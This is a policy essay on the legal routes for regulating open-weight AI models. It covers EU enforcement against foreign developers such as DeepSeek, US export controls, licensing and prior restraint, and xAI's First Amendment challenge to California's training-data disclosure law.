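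Italy's dispute with DeepSeek shows the strength and limits of a national regulator's power over a foreign developer. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

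Some foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office. Having a representative gives the regulator someone to contact, but a developer willing to ignore the Act can also refuse to appoint one.

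Hosts are easier to find. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer Chinese open-weight models, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. Few people own the eight-processor server that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs, so most will use it through a host. The largest models therefore depend most on companies that Western governments can reach. But the AI Act doesn't treat a hosting platform as the model's provider, so the Commission would need the platform's cooperation or another law. One such law is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which authorities can order hosts to remove illegal content.

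Business users may matter even more. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises companies to check licensing, intellectual property, privacy and security before they deploy an open-weight model. From December 2027, companies that sell many kinds of high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to document how those systems work, and they will need information from the developers of the underlying models to do so. If enough companies reject models that lack proper documentation, a developer in Beijing will have a commercial reason to provide it.

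Mirrored copies don't weaken this kind of pressure much, since even a summary published a year late describes all of them.

### Whether norms reach Chinese companies better

Self-regulation hasn't led Chinese companies to disclose much, though in theory it should reach Moonshot or Alibaba as easily as Meta because it isn't limited by national borders. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that covered transparency. A year later DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly on the Transparency Index, and users evidently didn't punish them for it.

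The law's record is slightly better. By December 2026 four Chinese developers had published training-data summaries, though researchers had listed none from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. DeepSeek's summary got a poor grade, but community norms had never led the company to fill in a standard form about its data.

If Chinese companies ignore a mandate and Western ones obey it, only the Western companies bear the burden of disclosure. This is a serious objection to duties that expose trade secrets or delay a release, but a much weaker one to a duty that takes a few days' work, particularly when any developer that doesn't comply loses access to the same European customers.

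### Export controls

The US can also require companies to get a licence before they send a technology abroad, but its export rules generally don't apply to technology already published. The Biden administration's framework for AI exports, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025, covered only closed models' weights, as Just Security notes.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model for the first time. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the US, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The order was a letter to one company, and an
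 analysis in the Harvard Law Review describes it as unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

If the government applied such an order to unpublished weights, it would in effect ban open release, because anyone abroad could download the weights once they were public. But the order would bind only developers within reach of American law. The day after the Anthropic order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised it as available across borders, according to Lawfare. The day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

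Khawam thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints after weights are public. Processors are the most obvious chokepoint, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them and running one takes several. According to another Just Security article, controls can buy time but probably can't determine who leads in AI when open weights spread innovation around the world. Controls can therefore slow some developers down, but they don't require anyone to disclose anything to the public.

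Export controls also give officials a lot of discretion. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the administration would probably use them again on a company that didn't "cooperate". An American developer deciding whether to publish weights can't plan around a rule like that.

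### Licensing publication

Requiring permission before publishing weights raises a constitutional problem that a disclosure duty doesn't. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official approves.

The main precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department treated encryption as a weapon and refused permission. A federal judge ruled that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the restrictions were unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing finished. The case therefore never produced a final appellate verdict, as SAN's *The US has classified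 code as weapons before* notes.

The case also concerned source code, which people can read, unlike weights. One Lawfare essay argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Another calls language models close to "pure speech" because they are models of human expression, and says the strictest constitutional test should apply. A third, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that a chatbot's answers aren't really messages from one person to another, but that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

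Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections anyway. This is sensible because such a law might survive whichever view the courts take. When governments license speech, the Supreme Court has generally required clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A vague national-security standard with no deadline would meet none of these requirements. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also thinks the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

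This problem would directly affect the Sanders and Casar bill, because the bill would require authorisation to distribute certain models. A developer that only has to provide a training-data summary can publish its weights without waiting for approval.

### Compelled disclosure and the xAI case

A disclosure law still makes a company say things it would rather not, and courts treat that as a limit on free speech too. They apply one of three tests:

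| Test | Where it usually applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that compel or restrict non-commercial speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a law that fits it closely |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| The *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product | The disclosure isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome |

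Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the court should apply strict scrutiny, and claimed that the law was too vague and would take its trade secrets without compensation. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were complying with the law.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, for example by showing whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has mostly limited the *Zauderer* test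 to misleading advertisements. He found the trade-secret claim too general because xAI hadn't shown what was special about its own data.

California hasn't won yet, and the judge wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, because further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The EU's summaries have received poor grades for usefulness, and a company could use similar evidence in an American court to argue that a disclosure law achieves too little to justify compelling it to speak.

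The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must publish their summaries in the meantime. Even a win for California would settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

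The commercial-speech argument applies much better to xAI, which sells access to its Grok models, than it does to a volunteer who gives a model away. Exempting small non-commercial projects would therefore make a disclosure law fairer and easier to defend in court. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief on California's side, likewise asks for substantial leeway for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

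The kind of information a law requires companies to disclose matters too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with another of Musk's companies, X, against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law made companies take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to name data sources or publish test results is therefore easier to defend than a duty to explain which catastrophic risks a company considers acceptable.
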